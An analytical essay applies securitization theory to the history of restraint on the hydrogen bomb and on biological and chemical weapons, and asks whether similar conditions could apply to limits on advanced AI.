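# When states have restrained weapons they treated as vital to security, and whether advanced AI meets the same conditions

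## What is a securitized weapon, and what counts as restraint?

In arms control, states agree to limit their weapons. Most agreements cover weapons that governments can spare, but a few have limited weapons that governments had treated as matters of national survival. Five of these are the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the conventions banning biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), and two US–Soviet treaties, one on missile defence (1972) and one on intermediate-range missiles (1987). The nuclear-armed states have never accepted a comparable ban on nuclear arsenals themselves.

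Scholars of war have long asked why some of these weapons came under limits and others did not. The same question now arises for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Some people describe it as something a nation must have before its rivals do, and others as a danger to everyone. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think that a ban on all military uses of AI is unworkable, but that states could prohibit some uses under the right conditions. Comparing AI with the earlier weapons requires defining what it means to treat a weapon as a matter of survival and what counts as giving it up.

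### How a weapon becomes a matter of survival

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). The theory borrows from the philosophy of language the idea of a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, such as placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver argued in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* that calling something a security problem is also a speech act. By calling a development a security problem, an official claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

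President Harry Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb has all the parts of the 1998 model. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on a hydrogen bomb, potentially hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. He justified this by his responsibility as commander-in-chief to make sure the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor.

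Truman was the securitizing actor, a speaker whose office gave the claim authority. The referent object, the thing the speaker says needs protection, was the United States. The threat was a Soviet Union with atomic weapons. The audience was Congress, which paid for the programme, and, less directly, the American public. The extraordinary measure was an all-out weapons programme under secrecy laws that kept the design, and much of the argument over it, from the public. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) quotes the 1998 book on this last step: securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

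A speaker cannot securitize an issue alone. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which securitization is an understanding that a political community shares. By that definition, Truman's announcement would have failed as securitization if Congress had been indifferent. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a 2024 study of how China uses such appeals, Vuori distinguishes seeing a threat, persuading others of it, and acting against it. A government can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can build a weapon in secret without persuading anyone, though it then risks losing trust and popular support. Wæver also reserves the term "security problem" for one that could undo the political order itself, so that every other question depends on it.

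Weapons fit this model slightly awkwardly because the same weapon can be both the protection and the threat, as the hydrogen bomb was protection in American hands but would be a threat in Soviet hands. A securitized weapon is therefore one that a government has persuaded its audience it cannot safely do without, usually because a rival has it or may soon get it. Restraint needs explaining because the more frightening the weapon looks in the rival's hands, the harder it is to argue for going without it.

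### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Truman had heard a different account of the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against developing it. Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wrote in an annex to the committee's report that the weapon's existence would be a danger to "humanity as a whole". In their account, the referent object is humanity rather than the United States, and the threat is the bomb itself, whoever owns it, rather than the Soviet Union.

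*Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) added the term "macrosecuritization" to the theory for cases where the referent object, the thing to be protected, is larger than a state. This revised Wæver's 1995 position that the concept of security refers to the state, since no established tradition or practice existed for the security of anything bigger. The 2009 article keeps some of that caution, noting that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while anyone speaking for the whole system struggles to find an audience. Vuori adds that most countries have emergency laws that give officials new powers once the government declares a national emergency, whereas a declaration of global emergency usually triggers nothing.

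A large referent object (the thing to be protected) does not favour restraint by itself. Vuori, following Buzan and Wæver, counts the Cold War as a macrosecuritization because each camp claimed to defend a way of life open to all mankind, which gave both camps reasons to build more bombs. The campaign against nuclear weapons also counts as one, but it favoured restraint. The version that matters for restraint treats humanity as a whole, including the rival's population, as the thing to be protected.

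In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that security policy should take humankind as its referent object, the thing to be protected, and that a national-security frame could make threats to human survival worse. Nuclear deterrence, for example, protects a nation by threatening retaliation against attackers, but this requires keeping weapons that endanger everyone. Sears later developed a theory of why appeals to protect humankind tend to fail. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* (2025) treats deterrence and human survival as rival securitizations, and adds that putting humanity first would have significant drawbacks of its own.

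*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry 2023) examines what those drawbacks might be. Somebody has to speak for humanity, and Hobson and Corry worry that a powerful state would pass off its own interests as everyone's. They also doubt that the logic of security stays the same when it is applied to humanity instead of a state. That logic developed around sovereign states and emergency powers, and a planetary version might simply extend those powers. The worry about who speaks for humanity seems more serious for arms control. In 1949, a Soviet official could reasonably have questioned whether an appeal in humanity's name was really made on humanity's behalf when it came from the United States, the only other country with atomic bombs.

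### Three routes to restraint

A securitized weapon can come under limits in at least three ways, and they ask very different things of the governments involved.

Rival governments may both see the weapon itself as their common enemy and limit it to protect everyone, themselves included. For the hydrogen bomb, Truman and Stalin would both have had to see it that way, as Fermi and Rabi did. The precedent was poor, because when scientists and some politicians had called for international control of atomic energy a few years before, Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post that summarises a 2026 journal article.

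**Desecuritization.** An issue can also return from emergency politics to ordinary bargaining. Wæver generally preferred this outcome, under the slogan "less security, more politics!" His main example was détente, the easing of tension between the blocs in Europe. Western governments, notably West Germany's under Willy Brandt, accepted the existing order in Eastern Europe for the time being. This left the Eastern regimes with fewer excuses to treat contact with the West as an attack on their survival, and made room for argument over what counted as normal exchange or interference. Wæver called this process "negotiated desecuritization".

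That example concerns social contact and political change in Eastern Europe more than arms treaties, and it is one of four security debates that the essay works through. Wæver observes there that Western governments came to think of security mostly in military terms, while Eastern ones stretched the idea to cover their economies and outside meddling in their domestic affairs. A government that feels less threatened has more room to bargain, and this mechanism applies to weapons too. Hydrogen bombs would be desecuritized in this sense if officials bargained over them as they do over tariffs. But desecuritization need not produce any restraint. In the forms that Vuori describes, a new threat may replace the old one, or people may stop discussing the matter as one of security, and either could happen without any cut in warheads.

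A state can restrain a weapon for the sake of national security without changing its mind about the enemy. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that both would lose, limiting the damage if it came, and spending less on preparing for it. They therefore saw arms control as a part of military strategy that a government could pursue while trusting its rival very little.

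Fermi and Rabi had used similar reasoning alongside their appeal to humanity. They proposed that the United States invite other nations to pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They reasoned that a violator would have to test the weapon and that other countries would probably detect the test. If a country cheated anyway, the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. There is wartime evidence that this kind of calculation matters. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientist James Morrow, who studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always drew violations from the other, and restraint by one side alone was rare. Morrow's cases concern conduct in battle, so they are weaker evidence of whether states will stop building something in peacetime.

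A single treaty can combine all three routes, and public speeches are poor evidence of which of them produced it. A leader who limits a weapon for national advantage still has strong reason to cite humanitarian motives in public. Records of private deliberation are better evidence, as are what the state continued to build and whether it kept to the limit after the military calculation changed.

### Kinds of arms control

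Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements between states to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. Restraint is a wider term that covers any case in which a state forgoes a weapon or activity within its reach, whether by treaty, by tacit understanding or by its own choice. Renouncing a weapon the state could never have built does not count. Lamberth and Scharre's examples of tacit restraint include the limited deployment of anti-satellite weapons by the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. They find that an agreement's success depends mostly on each side's fear that the other will respond in kind, and that its legal status makes little difference.

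Agreements also differ in how much they take away:

- A **ban on possession** removes the weapon altogether, as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons do.
- A **limit on numbers** lets each side keep the weapon up to a ceiling. New START, a US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side.
- A **limit on testing** leaves existing arsenals alone and makes new designs harder to develop. Had both powers accepted one in 1950, it could have stopped the hydrogen bomb before it existed. A decade later it could no longer do that.
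- A **limit on use** leaves the weapon in the arsenal and restricts what armed forces may do with it. Such limits are fragile when they depend on fine distinctions. Early in the Second World War Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities, until German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and each side retaliated.

The five treaties also differ in verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. National technical means are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic or radiation sensors. On-site inspection means sending people to the other party's territory or facilities with its consent.

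| Treaty | Dates | Parties | What it forbids | How parties check it | In force at the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Signed August 1963; in force October 1963 | United States, Soviet Union and Britain at first; now more than 120 states, without China or France | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | National technical means | Yes |
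| Biological Weapons Convention | Opened for signature April 1972; in force March 1975 | More than 185 states | Developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins for non-peaceful purposes, and the means to deliver them | No inspection system; consultation, and complaints to the UN Security Council | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Signed May 1972; in force October 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia | Nationwide defence against long-range ballistic missiles; each side could keep two sites, and only one after a 1974 protocol | National technical means | No; the United States withdrew in June 2002 |
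| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signed December 1987; in force June 1988 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia and other successor states | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection until 2001, data exchanges, national technical means | No; the United States withdrew in August 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opened for signature January 1993; in force April 1997 | 193 states | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons; parties must destroy their stocks | Declarations, and on-site inspection by an international organisation | Yes |

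### Four proposed conditions

Four explanations come up again and again for why states accept limits like these.

- **Low military utility:** states give up a weapon when it adds little to their power to fight, deter or coerce, beyond what their other weapons already give them.
- **Verification:** states accept a limit when each can check the other's compliance well enough to react before cheating does serious harm.
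- **Shared trauma:** states accept a limit after a disaster or near-disaster has alarmed the publics or leaders of rival states alike.
- **Technological stalemate:** states accept a limit when they expect further effort on the weapon to bring neither side a lasting advantage.

Low utility and stalemate are easy to confuse. A weapon has low utility if its owner would lose little by giving it up. In a stalemate, the weapon may be extremely useful, and each side would feel unsafe without it, but the other side can soon cancel any advantage gained by building more or better ones.

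All four also depend on what leaders believe at the time, and well-informed people can disagree. Fermi and Rabi thought the hydrogen bomb added little to the security that atomic bombs already provided. That same winter, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told the government that renouncing the hydrogen bomb would weaken the country, and Truman sided with them.

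## Did states ban biological weapons because they had little military use?

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced the entire US biological arsenal without asking any other country for anything in return. He overruled the Joint Chiefs, who had argued for keeping germ weapons. Almost twenty years earlier, Truman had sided with the Chiefs on the hydrogen bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature less than three years after Nixon's decision.

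The usual explanation for the ban is that biological weapons had little military use. This fits the American decision fairly well but the Soviet case badly, because the Soviet leadership signed the treaty while secretly expanding its own programme.

A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) to harm people, animals or crops. The United States began working on such weapons in 1942. By the late 1960s the Army had filled bomblets, spray tanks and other munitions with the deadly bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, three microbes meant to disable people, and two toxins. It kept these munitions in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas.

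### The American decision of 1969

Bad publicity led Nixon to consider what to do about biological weapons. In 1968 an open-air test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed about 3,000 sheep. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but officials and the public grouped chemical and biological weapons together as "CBW". US forces in Vietnam were also using tear gas and herbicides, which drew criticism at home and abroad.

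*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler 2001) collects declassified papers that document the decision almost week by week. On 30 April 1969 the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Laird expected the criticism to grow and asked for a study by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Morton Halperin, the co-author of *Strategy and Arms Control*, was by then on Kissinger's staff and supported an early study. On 28 May Kissinger ordered one in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He told the departments to examine the foreign threat, the military usefulness of the weapons, the rules for testing and stockpiling them, and whether the United States should ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons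 in war.

Nixon's science advisers finished their own study that summer and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent Kissinger, a former colleague there, papers with a similar message. The scientists argued that germs act too slowly to stop an attack, because infected soldiers can fight for days before they fall ill. Sunlight kills many microbes and wind carries them off course, so a commander could not rely on the right dose reaching the target. Nobody could be sure where an outbreak would end. The United States could also deter or punish a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, without keeping biological ones.

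The Joint Chiefs argued the opposite in their own paper. They wanted to keep an offensive capability because the threat of retaliation in kind might deter an enemy from using biological weapons, and because a president without them would have fewer ways to respond to an attack.

On 10 November the departments delivered a joint report setting out the options: keep lethal germ weapons, keep only incapacitating ones, or keep only research, with or without offensive work. Laird, whose department held the weapons, wanted to keep only research, for defence and to guard against technological surprise. A State Department memorandum of 17 November advised Secretary of State William Rogers to support him. The National Security Council met the next day.

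On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and would destroy its stocks. It would limit research to defence, although Nixon's written order allowed whatever offensive work the defensive research required. He also said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, and he endorsed the aims of a draft treaty against biological warfare that Britain had proposed that summer. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon summing up the scientists' last argument as "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

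Politics also played a part. The science adviser Lee DuBridge had urged Kissinger to publicize a renunciation widely, and the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it. Wampler notes with some surprise that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. They probably would have mentioned it if they had believed they were giving up something vital.

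The treatment of chemical weapons is better evidence that low military utility explains the ban. The same review covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the same critics attacked both, but the Pentagon valued chemical weapons more. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals. Toxins fell between the two categories. In December 1969 the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin in the stockpile, an incapacitating one, deserved further research, and Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

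The United States had never treated germ weapons as vital to its security in the way it had treated the hydrogen bomb. The programme was largely secret, and no president had told the public that the country's survival depended on it. Nixon therefore did not have to overcome a public belief that the country needed these weapons.

### What the field trials had shown

Nixon's public reasons for giving up biological weapons were weaker than the private ones. He said the weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and could cause global epidemics. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, called these claims "demonstrably false" in a 2000 review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme (*Biological warfare*, Issues in Science and Technology).

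Tucker's evidence comes from secret trials. In 1964 the United States ran Operation Shady Grove, a series of 20 night-time tests in the mid-Pacific. In each test, a Skyhawk attack bomber sprayed a line of infectious bacteria, and a steady breeze blew the cloud towards five tugboats carrying caged rhesus monkeys, in a line that stretched up to 100 miles downwind. In the largest test, a cloud 32 miles long travelled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious. If the cloud kept its length, the bacteria from one aircraft covered more than 1,900 square miles, about six times the land area of New York City.

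None of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so the fear of global epidemics made more sense for other arsenals. The Soviet programme, for example, later included smallpox, which does spread this way.

The trials disprove less than Tucker's phrase suggests. The Army held them over the open ocean at night in a steady wind, which are about the most favorable conditions for a microbe. Results over a city in daylight would be less consistent. More importantly, the trials measured killing power rather than military utility. A cloud that could sicken a city added little for a country that could already destroy it with a missile in half an hour. The trials weakened the claim that germs were too erratic to work, but not the arguments that they were slow and redundant. Redundancy was the argument Nixon repeated in private.

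Whether biological weapons are redundant also depends on who owns them. A country without nuclear arms might value weapons like those tested in Shady Grove. Tucker thought it plausible that American planners feared weaker states would use biological weapons as a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" to counter the US nuclear arsenal. On his reading, Nixon's renunciation was a deliberately misleading signal to other governments that biological weapons were not worth the effort. The United States would then have had a strong interest in a ban because the weapons worked.

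The claim that Nixon meant to persuade other governments that biological weapons were useless is an inference about his motive, and the later history gives it mixed support. Tucker argues that many more states would have pursued biological weapons if the United States had kept its own, which is possible but hard to check. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. The number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, several years after the US renunciation and after the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force, so if Nixon did intend this, some governments were slow to be persuaded.

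### A treaty without inspectors

Britain made the treaty possible by separating biological weapons from chemical ones. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing the two together, and chemical weapons were the harder problem because armies wanted to keep them. In July 1969 Britain submitted a draft that dealt only with biological weapons. Under it, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate.

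The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted one for biological weapons only. That August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, which left out Britain's proposed provision for investigations. States that suspected a violation could only consult each other or complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers held a veto.

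Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The American reasons for accepting such a weak text had more to do with how hard biological weapons programmes are to detect. A plant that makes vaccines uses much the same fermenters as a plant that makes anthrax, and a state can hide a weapons programme inside a real laboratory. Cross and Carus borrow a phrase from the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who puts biotechnology in an arms-control "dead zone". Military work looks like civilian work, and the technology is spread throughout the civilian economy, so inspectors would have to be very intrusive and might still miss a violation.

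The United States had also already given up its biological weapons, so it had nothing more to give up in exchange for other states' promises, even if it could not check them. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its nuclear arsenal. Officials who expected little harm from Soviet biological weapons could accept almost no verification. The weapons' low military utility thus made Nixon willing both to give them up and to trust a treaty without checks.

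The ban was hard to enforce even within the US government. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of biological agents and toxins against Nixon's orders. Wampler lists 100 grams of anthrax among them, along with smallpox, salmonella and the bacterium that causes botulism. A foreign government would have had far less chance than the US government of discovering the store.

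### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, after the superpowers had submitted their matching drafts of the treaty but before either had signed it, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated back to 1928. The new work went ahead under the cover of Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes and factories that also made some medicines.

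Cross and Carus estimate that the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for more than six decades. Most national programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have learned how to spread agents over large areas.

Historians have proposed several reasons for the expansion, but the archives that might settle the question remain mostly closed. One proposed reason is that scientists persuaded the leadership. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told Soviet leaders that the new molecular biology could produce weapons nobody had seen before. A weapons programme would also bring money to a field that Soviet ideology had crippled for decades. Cross and Carus find a similar pattern in several countries, where influential scientific advisers pushed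 for a programme with only vague ideas about its military use, and the military rationale came later. They also note that there is little evidence of any Soviet doctrine for using germs on the battlefield.

Suspicion of the United States may also help explain the Soviet decision of 1971. Soviet officials had grounds for it. In 1964 a retired general who had headed the American programme said publicly that a cloud of brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet attack on Western Europe. Nixon's order still allowed some offensive research for defensive purposes, which could look from outside like a weapons programme under a new name. Wampler adds the CIA's secret store to the list of likely Soviet motives, but the Church committee exposed it only in 1975, so it could have reinforced the decision but not caused it.

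American intelligence may have deliberately made the suspicion worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and historian of the Cold War, argued in 2000 that it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological programme that continued after Nixon's announcement. The deception might have led the Soviet Union to waste money on a dead end, but if Soviet leaders believed it, it also gave them a reason to cheat on a treaty that Washington wanted them to keep. Nobody has shown how much the reports influenced the decision, and the scientists' ambitions would have pushed the leaders in the same direction anyway.

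The lack of inspections made the treaty easier to sign, whatever a government's motive. A government that wanted to keep biological weapons as an option could sign, gain diplomatic credit and continue its weapons work with little risk of exposure.

The Soviet biological weapons programme took about twenty years to come to light. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and many Western scientists found that believable. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the network. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and said that it had ended. The United States, Britain and Russia agreed that year to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down before outsiders saw the Russian military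 laboratories. In April 2025 the US government still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

National technical means, such as satellites, could count missile silos but were of little help in detecting biological weapons programs. US intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet program. Cross and Carus write that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's joint intelligence assessments, called this error the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

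Low military utility cannot fully explain the Soviet case. The United States and the Soviet Union were both nuclear superpowers, yet at about the same time that the United States scrapped its biological arsenal, the Soviet Union built the largest in history. Either Soviet leaders saw military value in biological weapons that the Americans had missed, or they built them for reasons largely unrelated to military value. Either way, one government's low opinion of a weapon does not predict what its rival will do.

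### Utility or taboo

Some scholars think states avoid biological weapons mainly because people find them disgusting and immoral, rather than because they have little military use. Bentley (2023) makes this case in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*. Disease is invisible and invades the body, victims cannot run from it, and some diseases keep spreading after the attack. People therefore put germs in a different category from bullets and bombs, and governments share the feeling or at least have to respect it.

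Bentley cites the Convention's preamble, which calls the use of these weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". James Leonard, a US diplomat who worked on the treaty, said that it would get the taboo "on the books". Bentley also notes that after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States did not restart its own, and other governments condemned the Soviet Union instead of copying it. After COVID-19 showed what a biological attack might look like, American and British security strategies put more emphasis on norms against such weapons.

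Tucker also believed in the taboo. He traced efforts to outlaw toxic weapons back to the Middle Ages and attributed them to an innate human aversion to poison and disease. Regis had argued that germs are "exceedingly poor weapons" because they are silent and slow, and so cannot provide the display of force that makes an enemy surrender. Tucker replied that an invisible threat may frighten soldiers more than a visible one, as veterans of the 1991 Gulf War said the threat of Iraqi germ weapons had.

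Cross and Carus take the other side. In their judgement, limited utility "almost certainly outweighs" the taboo as an explanation for how few programmes exist. They rely on several facts:

- Only one country, Japan, has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. The smaller attacks on record achieved little or nothing.
- Britain, France and the United States all gave up their germ weapons and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.
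- Critics have said for years that the norm against these weapons is weakening, but the number of state programmes has not gone up.
- States do break the norm when they see a use for it. Several intelligence services have used toxins in assassinations, where a quiet and deniable death is exactly what the killers want.

The assassinations are the most telling of these because they suggest that governments used the agents only where they work. If disgust had held governments back, it should also have stopped them from poisoning dissidents.

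Bentley's evidence is harder to interpret. States that care little about a weapon can denounce it in a preamble without giving up anything they value, and Cross and Carus say that governments gladly outlaw marginal weapons if doing so improves their diplomatic standing. The United States did not restart its programme in response to the Soviet one, but that fits both theories, because a government would have held back whether it found germs repugnant or thought nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The taboo also does not easily explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 but kept chemical weapons, which carry a taboo of their own.

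But the taboo explains why states kept their biological weapons programmes secret, which low military utility cannot. Only the United States and Egypt ever admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were running. Governments do not usually work so hard to hide a weapon that is merely ineffective. Cross and Carus accept that the secrecy points to the influence of norms and treaties.

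Secrecy also makes biological weapons less useful. A state cannot deter an enemy with an arsenal it denies having, which Cross and Carus give as one reason these weapons make a poor deterrent. Part of the low utility they measure today therefore results from the norm, because the treaty forced any state that wanted the weapons to hide them. In 1969 the norm was weaker. The United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol and the Army stored its germ bombs legally, so the judgement that the weapons had little use came before the treaty reduced their usefulness further. The taboo and utility explanations partly overlap, but utility better explains the origin of the ban.

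Fear of a common catastrophe seems to have mattered less than either. Some researchers and officials now describe engineered pandemics as a threat to all of humanity, a kind of appeal that Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritization. Cross and Carus think these appeals have largely failed, since governments have not responded with far-reaching emergency measures. Russia's long campaign of false claims about American germ laboratories in Ukraine also did not lead other countries to start their own biological weapons programmes.

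### Verification since 2001

A ban that rests on low utility is safe only while the weapons stay unattractive. Cross and Carus expect them to stay that way, because earlier advances in biology did not lead more states to start programmes. In October 2025, they also considered AI's effect on the threat unproven, especially when less skilled people use it, but AI systems have become much more capable since then. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Paxton and Yassif are more worried. They stress that without monitoring or enforcement, it is very hard to know what countries are doing in their laboratories or whether the work is legitimate.

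Governments have made one serious attempt to add verification to the Convention. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them, and would have allowed investigations when another state suspected a violation. The George W. Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. Wampler records that the administration doubted anyone could verify compliance and feared that visits would expose American defensive research and companies' business secrets. The first objection was close to the reasoning of 1971. The other two reflected the large biotechnology industry and growing biodefence programme that the United States now had to protect.

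The United States opposed new verification talks for more than two decades after that. Then, on 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (quoted in Responsible Statecraft). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, endorsed the idea at once, although five months earlier the United States had accused Russia of running an offensive programme.

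Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in what he said. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the Convention's members to stop picking over the details and use the political opening. But the details affect whether such a system could work. Software might sort through declarations, trade records, scientific papers and satellite images faster than people can, but governments would still have to hand over information about what happens inside their laboratories, which the United States refused to do in 2001. For everyone to trust the system, it would also have to satisfy countries that do not trust whoever builds it.

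The Convention's members have been negotiating in a working group on how to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification among its seven topics, but they did not finish in 2025. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the August 2026 session, the second-to-last in a four-year process. Delegates made their clearest progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained far apart on transfer controls, where some states want easier access to biological materials and know-how for peaceful purposes and others want to keep the right to refuse transfers. Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (November 2026) called for an even wider scope, with measures that cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and military equipment.

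After August, the group had five negotiating days left to complete its report. Its recommendations go to a review conference in 2027, where any member of the Convention can block an inspection system because the members decide by consensus.

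## Why were chemical weapons banned after decades of use and stockpiling?

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. It also required armies to give up more, because they had fought with gas in several wars and stockpiled it for most of a century. Nixon had kept the American chemical stocks in 1969, and the Soviet stocks were even larger.

Governments banned chemical weapons in stages, outlawing gas shells in 1899, the use of any poison gas in war in 1925, and finally possession in 1993.

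### Gas in the First World War

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. No army had such a shell yet. In *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of why states have so rarely used chemical and nuclear weapons, Price and Tannenwald write that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it hardly mattered. The ban applied only to wars among the signatories and lapsed if an outside country joined the fighting.

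On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. Lamberth and Scharre point out that the attack was technically allowed because the 1899 Hague declaration on gas covered only projectiles. Germany's legal case was weaker under a separate Hague rule against poison. German officials also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

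The defenders fled and left a gap several miles wide, but Germany had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. Britain replied with chlorine at Loos that September, and some of the gas drifted back over British troops. Both sides then developed better masks and more harmful gases, which they fired in the shells they had promised not to use. Phosgene damages the lungs. Mustard gas, which Germany introduced in July 1917, burns the skin and eyes and can stay on the ground for days. Gas never gave either side a decisive victory. By the usual estimates, it caused about 1.3 million casualties, including about 90,000 deaths, roughly 1 percent of the war's military dead.

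### A promise not to strike first

Price and Tannenwald give the gas lobby's own propaganda much of the credit for the next ban, though the suffering in the trenches is the more obvious explanation. After World War I, chemical companies and military gas departments, especially in the United States and Britain, wildly exaggerated what new gases could do. The companies wanted tariffs against foreign competitors, and the departments wanted to survive peacetime cuts. Opponents of gas repeated the same frightening claims, so hardly anyone contradicted them, and the campaign led to demands for a ban.

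At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like other weapons and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed banning all use of gas. The other delegates agreed, again partly because they thought the ban was nothing new. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

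The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not its production or stockpiling. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. In effect, these governments promised not to use gas first, and they kept stocks to retaliate. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. In the Senate debate of the 1920s, Senator David Reed argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was more humane than using bayonets and shrapnel.

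A promise of this kind protected countries that could retaliate. Italy, which had ratified the Protocol, used mustard gas in 1935–36 against Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas in China from 1937.

### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In 1939 many Europeans expected gas attacks on their cities, and Britain had issued masks to almost its whole population. The major powers all had stocks of gas, but they did not use it on the battlefields of Europe, apart from a few small or disputed incidents. Nazi Germany did, however, murder more than two million people with gas in its death camps.

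Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and kill in tiny doses, while the Allies had none. But in 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who worked on the German programme, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make them too. Hitler therefore had reason to fear retaliation with nerve agents, although the Allies could only have responded with other chemical weapons, such as their large stocks of mustard gas.

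Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* looks instead at the habits and beliefs of the armed forces. Before the war, governments had hoped to limit submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of gas, but only the limit on gas held. On Legro's account, navies and air forces that had built their plans around submarines or bombers pushed to use them. Armies had not built their plans around gas, which contaminates ground and slows an advance.

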